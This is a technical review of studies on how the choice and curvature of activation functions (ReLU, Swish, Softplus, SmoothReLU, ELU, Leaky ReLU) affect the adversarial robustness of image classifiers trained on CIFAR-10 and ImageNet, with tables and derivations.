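- PReLU, with an adjustable slope k for negative inputs.
- PELU, which outputs a(eˣ − 1) for negative inputs, with a adjustable.
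- Swish, with adjustable sharpness β.
- Softplus, a smooth curve given by log(1 + e^(βx))/β, also with adjustable β.
- PReLU⁺, with an adjustable slope for positive inputs.
- ReBLU, which is zero for negative inputs and bends by an adjustable amount for positive ones.

They trained a separate network on clean images for each setting and held the parameter fixed during training. They repeated this three times for their main test, an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. They measured each network's robustness in two ways, using only the test images it had classified correctly. The first measure was the average smallest budget at which PGD-4 caused a mistake. The second was robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031 under Square Attack, the gradient-free random search from AutoAttack, limited to 1,000 queries.

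Robustness was clearly higher when PReLU and PELU gave positive outputs for negative inputs. For PReLU, this means the slope k for negative inputs is negative, the opposite sign from an ordinary Leaky ReLU. The benefit of a negative k declined when the slope became too steep. In ordinary ImageNet training, PReLU learned positive slopes, the less robust sign.

The worked example suggests one reason for this pattern. With k = −0.25, pre-activations of −1 and 0.5 give outputs of 0.25 and 0.5, so moving from one to the other changes the output by 0.25, half as much as with ReLU. But a unit whose pre-activation stays negative passes on more of the shift as the slope gets steeper in either direction. Dai and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the decline. They measured how much each network's output changed relative to the size of the perturbation, and this sensitivity followed the same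 pattern as robustness. However, they used PGD-10 to find the perturbations, so a network on which PGD works badly would also appear insensitive.

As β increased, robustness with Swish and Softplus first rose and then fell, and it was highest at values above 1. The trend was strong for Swish and weaker for Softplus. A normally trained network was therefore more robust with a version of Swish that bends more sharply than SiLU (Swish with β = 1) and lies closer to ReLU, which suggests that a smoother activation is not always safer. Changing the activation's shape for positive inputs, with PReLU⁺ and ReBLU, had no consistent effect.

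The patterns for PReLU, Swish and Softplus also appeared in two other architectures, and the main trends held on CIFAR-100. The trends were unclear on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where the PGD measure hardly varied and the two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. Clean accuracy varied with the activation, from 76.4% to 94.1% in one architecture. Because each network was tested only on images it had classified correctly, a less accurate network may have been tested on easier images.

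Dai and colleagues deliberately chose weak attacks, because a strong attack reduces the robust accuracy of almost any normally trained network to around zero, which would hide any differences between activations. Their PGD attack took four steps of 0.0078, so it could move a pixel by at most about 0.031 from its starting point, and their Square Attack was limited to a fifth of the queries that AutoAttack allows. They argue that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the trends, since PGD, which uses gradients, and Square Attack, which does not, gave similar rankings on CIFAR-10. That is reasonable evidence, but both attacks could still miss adversarial examples that a longer search would find.

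The results show which activations make a normally trained network somewhat harder to attack with limited effort, but not that any of these networks would resist a determined attacker. Dai and colleagues did not expect such resistance. They used the trends to design a new activation for adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks keep enough accuracy under AutoAttack for a meaningful comparison.

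## What a continuous derivative changes in adversarial training

Dai and colleagues expected the activation to matter most in combination with adversarial training, and Xie and colleagues had already tested that combination on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with several activations. Under PGD-200 at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU and 42.3% with SiLU. Clean accuracy was also 0.9 percentage points higher with SiLU.

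Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to smoothness, since ReLU's slope jumps at zero while SiLU's changes continuously. This explanation is harder to establish than the gain itself because SiLU differs from ReLU in other ways that could also explain it. SiLU responds to negative inputs, produces negative outputs, and curves over a much wider range of pre-activations.

The training attack was PGD-1, a weak attack that takes a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget. It needs only two gradient computations per image, compared with eight for PGD-7, and on a dataset as large as ImageNet that saving determines whether the experiment is feasible. The test attack was much more thorough, taking 200 steps of size 1/255.

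### How a jump in slope could spoil a gradient

A pre-activation is almost never exactly zero, so ReLU nearly always has a well-defined slope. The problem is that the slope changes abruptly, from 0 at −0.01 to 1 at 0.01, so a tiny change in the image or the weights can switch a unit's contribution to the gradient fully on or off.

Take the attacker's gradient first. Suppose one pixel feeds two units. Unit A has a pre-activation of −0.1, and if it were active, raising the pixel would increase the loss through it at a rate of 2. Unit B is active, and raising the pixel reduces the loss through it at a rate of 0.3. With ReLU, only B counts:

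0 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.3

The attack lowers the pixel. But it also changes thousands of other pixels in the same step, and together these changes may well lift A above zero. The derivative is then 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so the attack should have raised the pixel. PGD with many steps would correct this at the next gradient, but PGD-1 computes the gradient only once.

Now replace ReLU's slope with that of Softplus at β = 10, which is σ(10x). At −0.1 this slope is 0.27, and at B's pre-activation, say 1, it is almost exactly 1:

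0.27 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.24

The single step now moves the pixel upwards. (If the other pixels had pushed A further down, ReLU's answer would have been the right one. A smooth slope hedges between the two outcomes and is only better on average, if at all.)

The weight update has the same weakness. The optimiser computes one gradient and then adjusts all the weights at once. A unit just below zero contributes nothing to that gradient, even though the update may make it active. Ordinary training has this problem too, but Xie and colleagues argue that it does more harm in adversarial training, where it also affects the gradient used to create the attack. A weak attack produces an easy training example, and the optimiser then computes its own flawed gradient on that example.

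An activation function can have a continuous derivative and still behave almost exactly like ReLU. Softplus with β = 1,000 does so for an attack step of any realistic size, because its slope climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 between pre-activations of about −0.005 and 0.005. At β = 10 the same climb spans −0.46 to 0.46, which is wide enough to affect a fair number of units. So if the mechanism is right, the benefit comes from a bend that is wide compared with the typical movement of a pre-activation, and the continuous derivative is a side effect.

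### Smoothing the gradient but not the network

To test the mechanism, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the derivative of Softplus with β = 10 in backpropagation. They could make this substitution for the attack, the weight update or both. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under PGD-200 at 4/255.

| Softplus slope used in | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
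| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Smoothing the attacker's gradient raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Harder training examples usually have both effects, so the result fits the idea that the attack had improved. Smoothing the optimiser's gradient raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points and also raised clean accuracy. Smoothing both gradients raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the 4.3-point sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two gains have largely separate causes.

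This is the most convincing part of the study, because all four finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks with different weights. The test attack runs against ReLU in every row, so gradient masking by a new activation cannot explain the differences.

However, the ablation does not isolate smoothness. Softplus has a continuous slope, but that slope is also positive for negative pre-activations (0.27 at −0.1 and 0.05 at −0.3). Inactive units near the threshold therefore receive a gradient that ReLU would block, and this alone might account for the improvement. A leak alone was not enough in the clean training runs of *The Resurrection of the ReLU*, but those networks were never exposed to adversarial attacks.

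It is also a little misleading to call the substituted gradients better in quality, as is common in this argument. Although they turned out to be more useful, they are no longer the gradients of the network that produces the outputs, and they are wrong at every unit near the threshold.

### Replacing ReLU altogether

Xie and colleagues next used smooth functions in both passes. Softplus with β = 10 reached 38.7% under PGD-200 at 4/255, and SiLU reached 42.3%. GELU's result, which they show only as a point on a chart, falls between these two. Every smooth function they tried was at least 5.7 points more robust than ReLU. They also checked the networks with stronger attacks.

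In the Softplus ablation, changing only the backward slopes took the ReLU network from 33.0% to 36.9%, and also changing the forward pass added another 1.8 points. About two thirds of the improvement from Softplus therefore came from the gradients used in training.

The same calculation does not work for SiLU, because these experiments don't show how a ReLU network would have performed with SiLU's slope in the backward pass. Softplus and SiLU differ by 3.6 points, almost as much as the whole effect of smoothing both gradients in the ablation. A continuous derivative cannot explain this gap, since both functions have one. Softplus at β = 10 follows ReLU closely except near zero, while SiLU bends much more gradually and dips below zero, so at least one of these differences must matter.

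Xie and colleagues also trained a much larger network, EfficientNet-L1, which reached a clean accuracy of 82.2% and a robust accuracy of 58.6%, compared with 72.7% and 47.0% for the best earlier defence. This shows that a large, robust and very accurate network can use a smooth activation. It provides little evidence of how much the activation contributed, because the networks compared have different architectures.

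### SmoothReLU and the response to negative inputs

All the replacements so far respond to negative inputs, which ReLU does not. To remove this difference, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input and rounds off the corner on the positive side only:

f(x) = x − log(βx + 1)/β if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0

For positive inputs, the function's slope is βx/(βx + 1), which starts at 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. The slope doesn't jump at zero, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. Each layer learns its own β.

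The slopes near zero show how differently these functions achieve smoothness.

| Function | x = −0.1 | x = 0.01 | x = 0.1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| SmoothReLU, β = 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| SiLU | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

SmoothReLU reached 40.3% accuracy under PGD-200 at 4/255, 7.3 points above ReLU and only 2.0 below SiLU. Like ReLU, it outputs zero and passes no gradient when the pre-activation is negative, so most of SiLU's gain over ReLU on ImageNet does not depend on a response below zero. This weakens the idea that Leaky ReLU and PReLU should help because they pass gradient through units that ReLU would make inactive, at least in this setting.

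It also means that the example with units A and B cannot be the whole mechanism. Unit A, at −0.1, contributes nothing to the attack's gradient with SmoothReLU either. But SmoothReLU gives less weight to units slightly above zero. At 0.01, ReLU has a derivative of 1, even though a tiny decrease would switch the unit off, whereas SmoothReLU with β = 10 has a derivative of about 0.09. Reducing the weight of units that are about to switch off seems to be as useful as including those that are about to switch on.

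SmoothReLU also differs from ReLU in that its output is lower for every positive input. At β = 10, for example, an input of 0.5 gives 0.32. If an attack moves a pre-activation from −1 to 0.5, a ReLU unit's output rises by 0.5 and a SmoothReLU unit's by 0.32, so the SmoothReLU unit passes on less of the change. However, larger weights in the next layer could easily cancel this out, and Dai and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing the function's shape for positive inputs in normally trained networks. The lower output is therefore unlikely to explain the 7.3 points, though it remains a possible explanation.

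SmoothReLU has a learned β as well as a continuous derivative, so some of its gain could come from fitting its shape to each layer, as PReLU's gain did in ordinary training.

### ELU with a kink and CELU without one

The second control instead adds a kink to a smooth function. ELU, the exponential linear unit, equals x for positive inputs and a(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope is a just left of zero and 1 just right of it. At the usual setting, a = 1, the two slopes match and ELU is smooth. At any other setting, the slope jumps by |1 − a| at zero.

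CELU is a variant of ELU that divides x by a inside the exponential, giving a(e^(x/a) − 1) for negative inputs. Its slope there is e^(x/a), which reaches 1 at zero whatever the value of a, so CELU stays smooth. The two functions are identical at a = 1, and both level off at −a for strongly negative inputs.

Xie and colleagues raised the parameter a from 1 to 2 in both ELU and CELU and trained a ResNet-50 at each setting. ELU lost up to 7.9 points of robust accuracy under PGD-200 at 4/255, while CELU never lost more than 0.5. With 50,000 validation images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points from sampling alone, so unlike ELU's, CELU's losses are close to sampling noise.

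Comparing ELU with CELU is cleaner than comparing SmoothReLU with ReLU. For the same a, ELU and CELU are identical for positive inputs, have the same lower bound, and respond to negative inputs. At a = 2, ELU's derivative jumps by 1 at zero, the same amount as ReLU's.

ELU and CELU also differ in their maximum slope, which could matter a good deal. With a = 2, CELU's slope never exceeds 1, but ELU's is 2 just below zero, so ELU magnifies small changes there. If an attack raises a pre-activation from −1 to 0.5, the ELU unit's output rises by 1.76 and the CELU unit's by 1.29. Through ten layers, the maximum slopes in the Lipschitz bound would multiply to 1,024 for ELU and to 1 for CELU. The bound is loose, but an activation that amplifies perturbations could lose robustness with or without a kink. Values of a below 1 would be more informative, because they create a jump in the derivative without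 a slope above 1.

The two controls together are decent evidence that smoothness itself has an effect. Removing ReLU's kink while leaving negative inputs at zero produced most of the gain, and adding a kink to ELU produced a loss of similar size. Each control has a different confounding factor, and both factors would have to coincidentally mimic the effect of smoothness to explain these results.

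### Whether ReLU only needed better training

If ReLU's kink only makes a single-step attack less accurate, adding steps should compensate. Xie and colleagues trained the ReLU network against PGD-2, which raises gradient computations per image from two to three. Robust accuracy under PGD-200 rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points from smoothing the attacker's gradient, which required no extra computation.

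This weakens the objection that the whole effect is an artefact of PGD-1, but two steps are still very few. Most CIFAR-10 studies train against seven or ten, and the second step may well matter less than the next several combined. However, most of the gain in the ablation came from the weight update, and adding attack steps would not change how the optimiser computes its own gradient.

Xie and colleagues also tried training the ReLU network for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.8. They took this as a sign that longer training cannot make up for ReLU's poor gradients. Robust overfitting is at least as likely an explanation, in which case the network trained for too long and the result is weak evidence about its gradients.

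### The exception on CIFAR-10

The pattern held only partly on CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU again did better than ReLU, by between 0.7 points (GELU) and 2.3 points (Softplus), but SiLU and ELU did clearly worse. SiLU had been the best activation on ImageNet, so smoothness alone does not explain the difference in its ranking.

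Both failures also appeared on the training images, where error was 4.1 points higher with SiLU than with ReLU, and 10.6 points higher with ELU. The networks had trouble learning the training set rather than overfitting it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a smooth activation gives the optimiser better gradients. Xie and colleagues note that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is sensitive to its settings, and leave the search for suitable ones to later work. That may be the explanation, but if so, a single training recipe can't settle which activation is best.

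The other three functions also produce much smaller gains than they do on ImageNet. Singla and colleagues note that later studies found a less clear advantage for smooth activations in general than Xie and colleagues had reported.

A later version of the study, *Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale* (2023), gives the same ImageNet figures of 33.0% and 42.3% and still identifies ReLU's non-smoothness as the problem. It describes ImageNet as its focus. Limiting the claim about SiLU to ImageNet is sensible, given the results on the smaller dataset.

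### Catastrophic overfitting

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues credit SiLU and Leaky ReLU with reducing catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in training against single-step attacks. But they cite Singla and colleagues, who measured a different problem, robust overfitting, and used PGD-10, a multi-step attack, to train every network in their comparison of activations. Zhao and colleagues appear to have confused the two similar-sounding terms.

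Activations could plausibly affect catastrophic overfitting, because they influence how close to linear the loss stays along a single attack step. But the study the survey cites provides no evidence either way. Catastrophic overfitting also cannot explain the ImageNet results. Although Xie and colleagues trained against a single-step attack, their ReLU network still classified 33.0% of the images correctly under PGD-200, so it had not collapsed.

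The experiments of Singla and colleagues bear on smoothness. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an attack step size of 2/255, and tested it against PGD-20 with five restarts. They tried ReLU, SiLU, Leaky ReLU with unusually large negative slopes, and LiSHT. LiSHT, defined as x · tanh(x), is smooth and shaped like a rounded absolute value, so its outputs are positive on both sides of zero.

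| Activation | Smooth | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | yes | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.06 |
| ReLU | no | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.3 | no | 63.06% | 49.62% | 13.44 |
| SiLU | yes | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.5 | no | 52.74% | 48.71% | 4.03 |

At the end of training, SiLU and Leaky ReLU had greatly reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, but nearly all of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the training images. Test accuracy for the four functions other than LiSHT was within one percentage point. At its best checkpoint, the ReLU network was ahead of the SiLU network, at 51.06% against 49.41%.

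SiLU's large advantage on ImageNet is therefore absent here. Both the training attack and the dataset changed, so this comparison cannot show which is responsible. If it was the stronger attack, that would mean smoothness mainly compensates for a weak one. But the dataset may also explain the result, since SiLU had already done badly on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Xie and colleagues.

The results show more clearly that narrowing the gap doesn't require a continuous derivative. The Leaky ReLU networks differ from the ReLU network only in k, and raising k from 0 to 0.5 shrank the gap from 33 points to 4, the smallest of all, even though Leaky ReLU still has a kink at k = 0.5. LiSHT has no kink and had the largest gap, but its shape is so unlike ReLU's that its poor result can't be attributed to smoothness itself.

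## How sharply the activation bends, and robust overfitting

Leaky ReLU can nearly close the gap between training and test accuracy despite its kink, so Singla and colleagues looked for a property other than smoothness to explain robust overfitting. They chose curvature, the largest absolute second derivative of the activation function. In adversarial training, activations with low curvature overfit less, but the highest robust accuracy on test images has come from activations with quite high curvature.

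The second derivative f″(x) is the rate at which the slope changes with the pre-activation. As the pre-activation goes from −0.05 to 0.05, SiLU's slope rises from 0.475 to 0.525, while the slope of Swish with β = 10 rises from 0.26 to 0.74.

### The curvature of each activation

Differentiating each activation's slope once more gives its second derivative. For Swish, write s for σ(βx), whose derivative is βs(1 − s). Then

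f″(x) = βs(1 − s) · [2 + βx(1 − 2s)]

At x = 0, s is 1/2 and the second term in the brackets is zero, so the expression equals β · ¼ · 2 = β/2. This is the maximum, because s(1 − s) is largest at zero and βx(1 − 2s) is never positive. The other smooth functions also bend most sharply at zero.

| Function | Second derivative | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | βs(1 − s) | β/4 |
| Swish | βs(1 − s) · [2 + βx(1 − 2s)] | β/2 |
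| SiLU | as Swish, with β = 1 | 0.5 |
| GELU | φ(x) · (2 − x²) | 0.80 |
| LiSHT | (1 − tanh²x) · (2 − 2x·tanh x) | 2 |

ReLU and Leaky ReLU have a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Singla and colleagues instead use the size of the jump in slope, |1 − k|, where k is the slope for negative inputs, and call it approximate curvature. It is 1 for ReLU and 0.5 for Leaky ReLU with k = 0.5.

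This substitute works for ranking Leaky ReLUs against each other, but its values can't be compared with the curvatures in the table, because |1 − k| measures the total change in slope and curvature measures how fast the slope changes. Swish's slope changes by a total of 1 from far left to far right at every β, and β only determines how narrow the bend is. As β grows, Swish approaches ReLU and its curvature grows without limit, so ReLU's curvature is infinite on the table's scale.

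### How the activation's curvature enters the network

An attacker changes pixels, so what matters for robustness is how the whole network bends as the image changes. Singla and colleagues work this out for a network with one hidden layer and a single output score F, which assigns one class when F is negative and the other when F is positive:

F(u) = v₁f(x₁) + v₂f(x₂) + …, with xⱼ = wⱼ · u

Here wⱼ lists the incoming weights of unit j, and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. Differentiating once with respect to the pixels gives the gradient, v₁f′(x₁)w₁ + v₂f′(x₂)w₂ + …. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of pixels:

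H = v₁f″(x₁)w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂f″(x₂)w₂w₂ᵀ + …

Along a direction d of length 1, the second derivative of the score is the sum of the terms vⱼf″(xⱼ)(wⱼ · d)². It can therefore never exceed

(curvature of f) × (|v₁|‖w₁‖² + |v₂|‖w₂‖² + …)

Halving the activation's curvature halves this limit if the weights stay the same. The actual second derivative is usually well below the limit, because few units receive inputs exactly where f bends most and because outgoing weights of opposite sign cancel.

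Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already linked the Hessian to the smallest successful perturbation. Let c be the amount by which the score must rise to change the class, G the length of the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the second derivative along the direction where the score curves upward most. If the score is quadratic near the image, a perturbation of length r raises it by at most Gr + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound:

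smallest successful r ≥ (√(G² + 2νc) − G) / ν

With G = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound on the perturbation's length is about 1 when the score is almost linear (ν near zero), 0.5 at ν = 4, and 0.33 at ν = 12. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive an upper bound by moving along the most curved direction, and it too falls as ν increases.

The argument has several weak points:

- It needs the quadratic approximation to hold over the whole perturbation. A budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a CIFAR-10 image to move by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, and nothing ensures that the approximation is good that far out.
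- It holds G and c fixed, although training with a different activation changes both.
- It breaks down for ReLU. The Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero almost everywhere, so the formula treats the network as linear.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid the problem with ReLU by measuring how much the gradient changes over a finite distance and dividing by that distance. On this measure, Leaky ReLU's slope jump of 1 − k gives an effective curvature of (1 − k)/distance. Because this is proportional to 1 − k, there is some justification for Singla and colleagues' substitute.

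Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the quadratic assumption. They replace ν with a proven limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere, which turns the same formula into a guarantee. They also extend it to deep networks. For two functions of one variable, with p applied first and q second, the chain rule gives

(q(p(x)))″ = q′(p(x)) · p″(x) + q″(p(x)) · p′(x)²

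The curvature of a later layer is multiplied by the square of the slope of everything before it. Large weights in early layers can therefore outweigh a gentle activation. (Their formulas for whole networks assume an activation that never decreases, which rules out Swish and GELU.)

There is good evidence that a less curved loss makes a network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a penalty on the curvature of the loss to ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Low curvature ensures that a small gradient at the image stays small nearby. This is compatible with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since a linear network is easy to fool only if its gradient is large.

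The activation is only one contributor to the curvature of the loss, but Singla and colleagues found larger eigenvalues of the input Hessian in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks whose smooth activations had higher curvature. They present the theory as intuition for their experiments, not as proof that lower activation curvature means higher robustness.

### Changing β and k in adversarial training

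The experiments by Singla and colleagues support the claim about overfitting much better than the claim about robustness. They varied β in Swish and k in Leaky ReLU, and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same setup as in their other comparisons. They measured all robust accuracies at the end of training, using PGD-20 at 8/255 for those on test images.

| Activation | Curvature, or \|1 − k\| | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Gap | Clean, test images |
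|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 | 73.57% |
| Swish, β = 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 | 80.55% |
| Swish, β = 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 | 83.39% |
| Swish, β = 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 | 84.48% |
| Swish, β = 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 | 83.57% |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.74% | 48.71% | 4.03 | 79.56% |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.06% | 49.62% | 13.44 | 83.56% |
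| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.2 | 0.8 | 69.64% | 49.34% | 20.30 | 84.21% |
| ReLU, k = 0 | 1 | 82.46% | 49.47% | 32.99 | 83.73% |
| Leaky ReLU, k = −0.2 | 1.2 | 85.89% | 48.16% | 37.73 | 83.01% |

For Swish, raising β from 0.5 to 10 widens the gap from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but it also raises robust accuracy on test images by 5.4 points. The network with β = 0.5 has the smallest gap and the lowest robust accuracy of all on test images. At that β, Swish is close to the straight line x/2 for moderate pre-activations, so the gap is small because the network cannot fit even its training images well.

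The input Hessian argument implies the opposite order on test images, but it assumes fixed weights, and each network here learned its own. A more flexible activation evidently lets the network learn better weights, and this benefit outweighs the harm from the extra curvature, at least up to β = 10.

For Leaky ReLU, robust accuracy on test images barely changes between k = 0 and k = 0.3, while the gap shrinks from 33 points to 13. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the differences of up to 0.3 points between these networks are within sampling error. Singla and colleagues give ReLU's final robust accuracy as 49.47% here and 49.25% in another table, with identical training and clean accuracies. A moderately large k therefore removes much of the overfitting without visibly reducing robust or clean accuracy, but it doesn't improve test robustness.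 At k = 0.5, clean accuracy falls as well.

Leaky ReLU with k = 0.2 and Swish with β = 2 have almost identical results in every column, although only Leaky ReLU has a kink. Both make the unit more linear across the usual range of pre-activations, Leaky ReLU by reducing the total change in slope and Swish by spreading the change over a wider range. This added linearity is a more plausible cause of the smaller gap than the maximum second derivative.

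Two other results suggest that curvature is an incomplete measure. LiSHT and Swish with β = 4 both have a curvature of 2, but LiSHT's gap was 45 points and Swish's was 33. LiSHT's slope runs from −1 to 1, twice the total change in Swish's slope. Swish with β = 10 also had a larger gap than ReLU, even though ReLU bends more sharply. One possible reason is that the smooth function gives more useful gradients, as Xie and colleagues argue, and so helps the network fit its training images.

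### Early stopping and CIFAR-100

Accuracy at the end of training overstates the advantage of activations that resist overfitting, because an earlier checkpoint can be used instead. Much of that advantage disappears with early stopping based on held-out images. The following table gives the robust accuracies that Singla and colleagues report on both datasets, again for ResNet-18 under PGD-20 at 8/255.

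| Activation | CIFAR-10, early stopping | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, early stopping | CIFAR-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 50.31% | 47.21% | 22.48% | 18.62% |
| ReLU | 51.06% | 49.25% | 25.91% | 18.81% |
| GELU | 50.15% | 49.31% | 26.33% | 21.56% |
| SiLU | 49.41% | 48.91% | 25.82% | 24.29% |

With early stopping on CIFAR-10, ReLU outperformed GELU by 0.9 points and SiLU by 1.7. Swish with β = 10 outperformed ReLU by 0.33 points in robust accuracy and 1.24 in clean accuracy, though the robust gain is too small to matter much.

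Robust overfitting is much more severe on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class. ReLU lost 7.1 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, while SiLU lost only 1.5. The final SiLU network was therefore 5.5 points more robust than the final ReLU network, and its clean accuracy was about a point higher. With early stopping, however, ReLU, GELU and SiLU all fall within about half a point of each other.

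With a low-curvature activation, it matters less exactly when training stops, which is useful when training takes a lot of compute or there are too few images to set some aside for validation. On this evidence, it does not make the network more robust than early stopping with ReLU does.

The benefit also depends on the network's width, which is the number of channels in its layers. Singla and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths and averaged the results of the last three passes through the data. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15. At large widths the two activations reached about the same robust test error, and Singla and colleagues conclude that low curvature may not help very wide networks.

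### A peak between 4 and 10

Singla and colleagues tested curvatures only up to 5. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested much higher curvatures and measured robustness with AutoAttack at 8/255. They built a family of activations by starting from Softplus and repeatedly taking the derivative and multiplying it by x. The derivative of Softplus is σ(βx), so the first step gives x · σ(βx), which is Swish. The second step gives a more complicated function with curvature β.

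Yu, Su and Zhu adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three functions, at every whole-number sharpness β from 1 to 50. They used DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation. At the same β, the three functions gave quite different robust accuracies. When plotted against curvature instead, the three accuracy curves nearly coincided up to a curvature of about 15. Accuracy rose until a curvature of about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined.

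The same pattern appeared with a wider network, with two other training methods (TRADES and DKL), and on CIFAR-100. In the direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the new functions had a curvature of 7.

| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, β = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Softplus, β = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
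| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.01 | infinite | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |

Swish with β = 14 was 3.4 points more robust than ReLU, 3.1 more than GELU and 6.7 more than SiLU, and it also had the highest clean accuracy. SiLU is Swish with β = 1, so the gap between the two suggests that some studies found "Swish" to be worse than ReLU because they used that value of β. Leaky ReLU with its usual small slope was no better than ReLU.

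These results agree with the Swish experiments of Singla and colleagues more than the two titles suggest. A sharpness of 10, which gave the highest test accuracy in the earlier table, corresponds to a curvature of 5, inside the range that Yu, Su and Zhu recommend. Dai and colleagues also found that a fairly high but finite sharpness worked best in normally trained networks. The studies differ mainly in the size of the gain. Singla and colleagues found that Swish beat ReLU by little more than a point at the end of training and by 0.33 points with early stopping, using a weaker attack and a different training method.

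Yu, Su and Zhu trained only one network per setting because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Choosing the best of 50 settings then tends to favour a run that scored well by chance. If random variation between runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 50 equally good settings would score about 0.7 points above their average. The paper does not describe a separate set of images for choosing the sharpness, so chance probably accounts for some of the reported 3.4-point gain. It can hardly account for all of it, because high scores cluster at neighbouring settings, in the same region for all three functions. The exact limits of 4 and 10 are less certain.

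ELU also casts doubt on the claim that curvature matters more than the form of the function. Its curvature of 1 is slightly higher than GELU's, yet it was 8.6 points less robust. Curvature predicts robustness well within a family of similar functions that all approach ReLU, and poorly outside it. (Yu, Su and Zhu list the curvature of Mish, a smooth function similar to SiLU, as 0.362. Its second derivative at zero is already 0.64, but this error does not affect their conclusion.)

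Their explanation for the peak involves a different Hessian, which contains second derivatives with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared error ½(F − y)², where y is now the target value, the second derivative with respect to an incoming weight is

(v · f′(x) · h)² + (F − y) · v · f″(x) · h²

where h is the number that the weight multiplies and v is the unit's outgoing weight. The activation's curvature enters through f″ and is multiplied by the prediction error F − y, which remains large during adversarial training. A highly curved activation can therefore make the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and earlier work has linked such sensitivity to worse accuracy on new images.

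Yu, Su and Zhu measured the overall size of these second derivatives and found that it was smallest at activation curvatures between 4 and 10. They used normally trained networks, so the pattern may differ under adversarial training. The formula alone also does not explain why the second derivatives grew again below a curvature of 4, where f″ is small. Clean accuracy fell along with curvature in that range, which they take as a sign that the networks were becoming too close to linear.

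### RCR-AF

An earlier activation from the same group gives a similar result, although its name hides the connection. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, define it as

f(x) = log(1 + e^(−βx))/β + x

Since x = log(e^(βx))/β, the two terms combine into log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which is Softplus. RCR-AF adds a limit on the input, clipping every pre-activation to the range from −66.7/β to 66.7/β before applying the function.

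With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the activation reached its highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 51.96%, at β = 36, compared with 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. The paper gives no perturbation budget of its own and follows an earlier training recipe. Its text gives 47.45% for SiLU, but the caption of the corresponding chart repeats GELU's 49.36%. A sharpness of β = 36 corresponds to a curvature of 9, again between 4 and 10.

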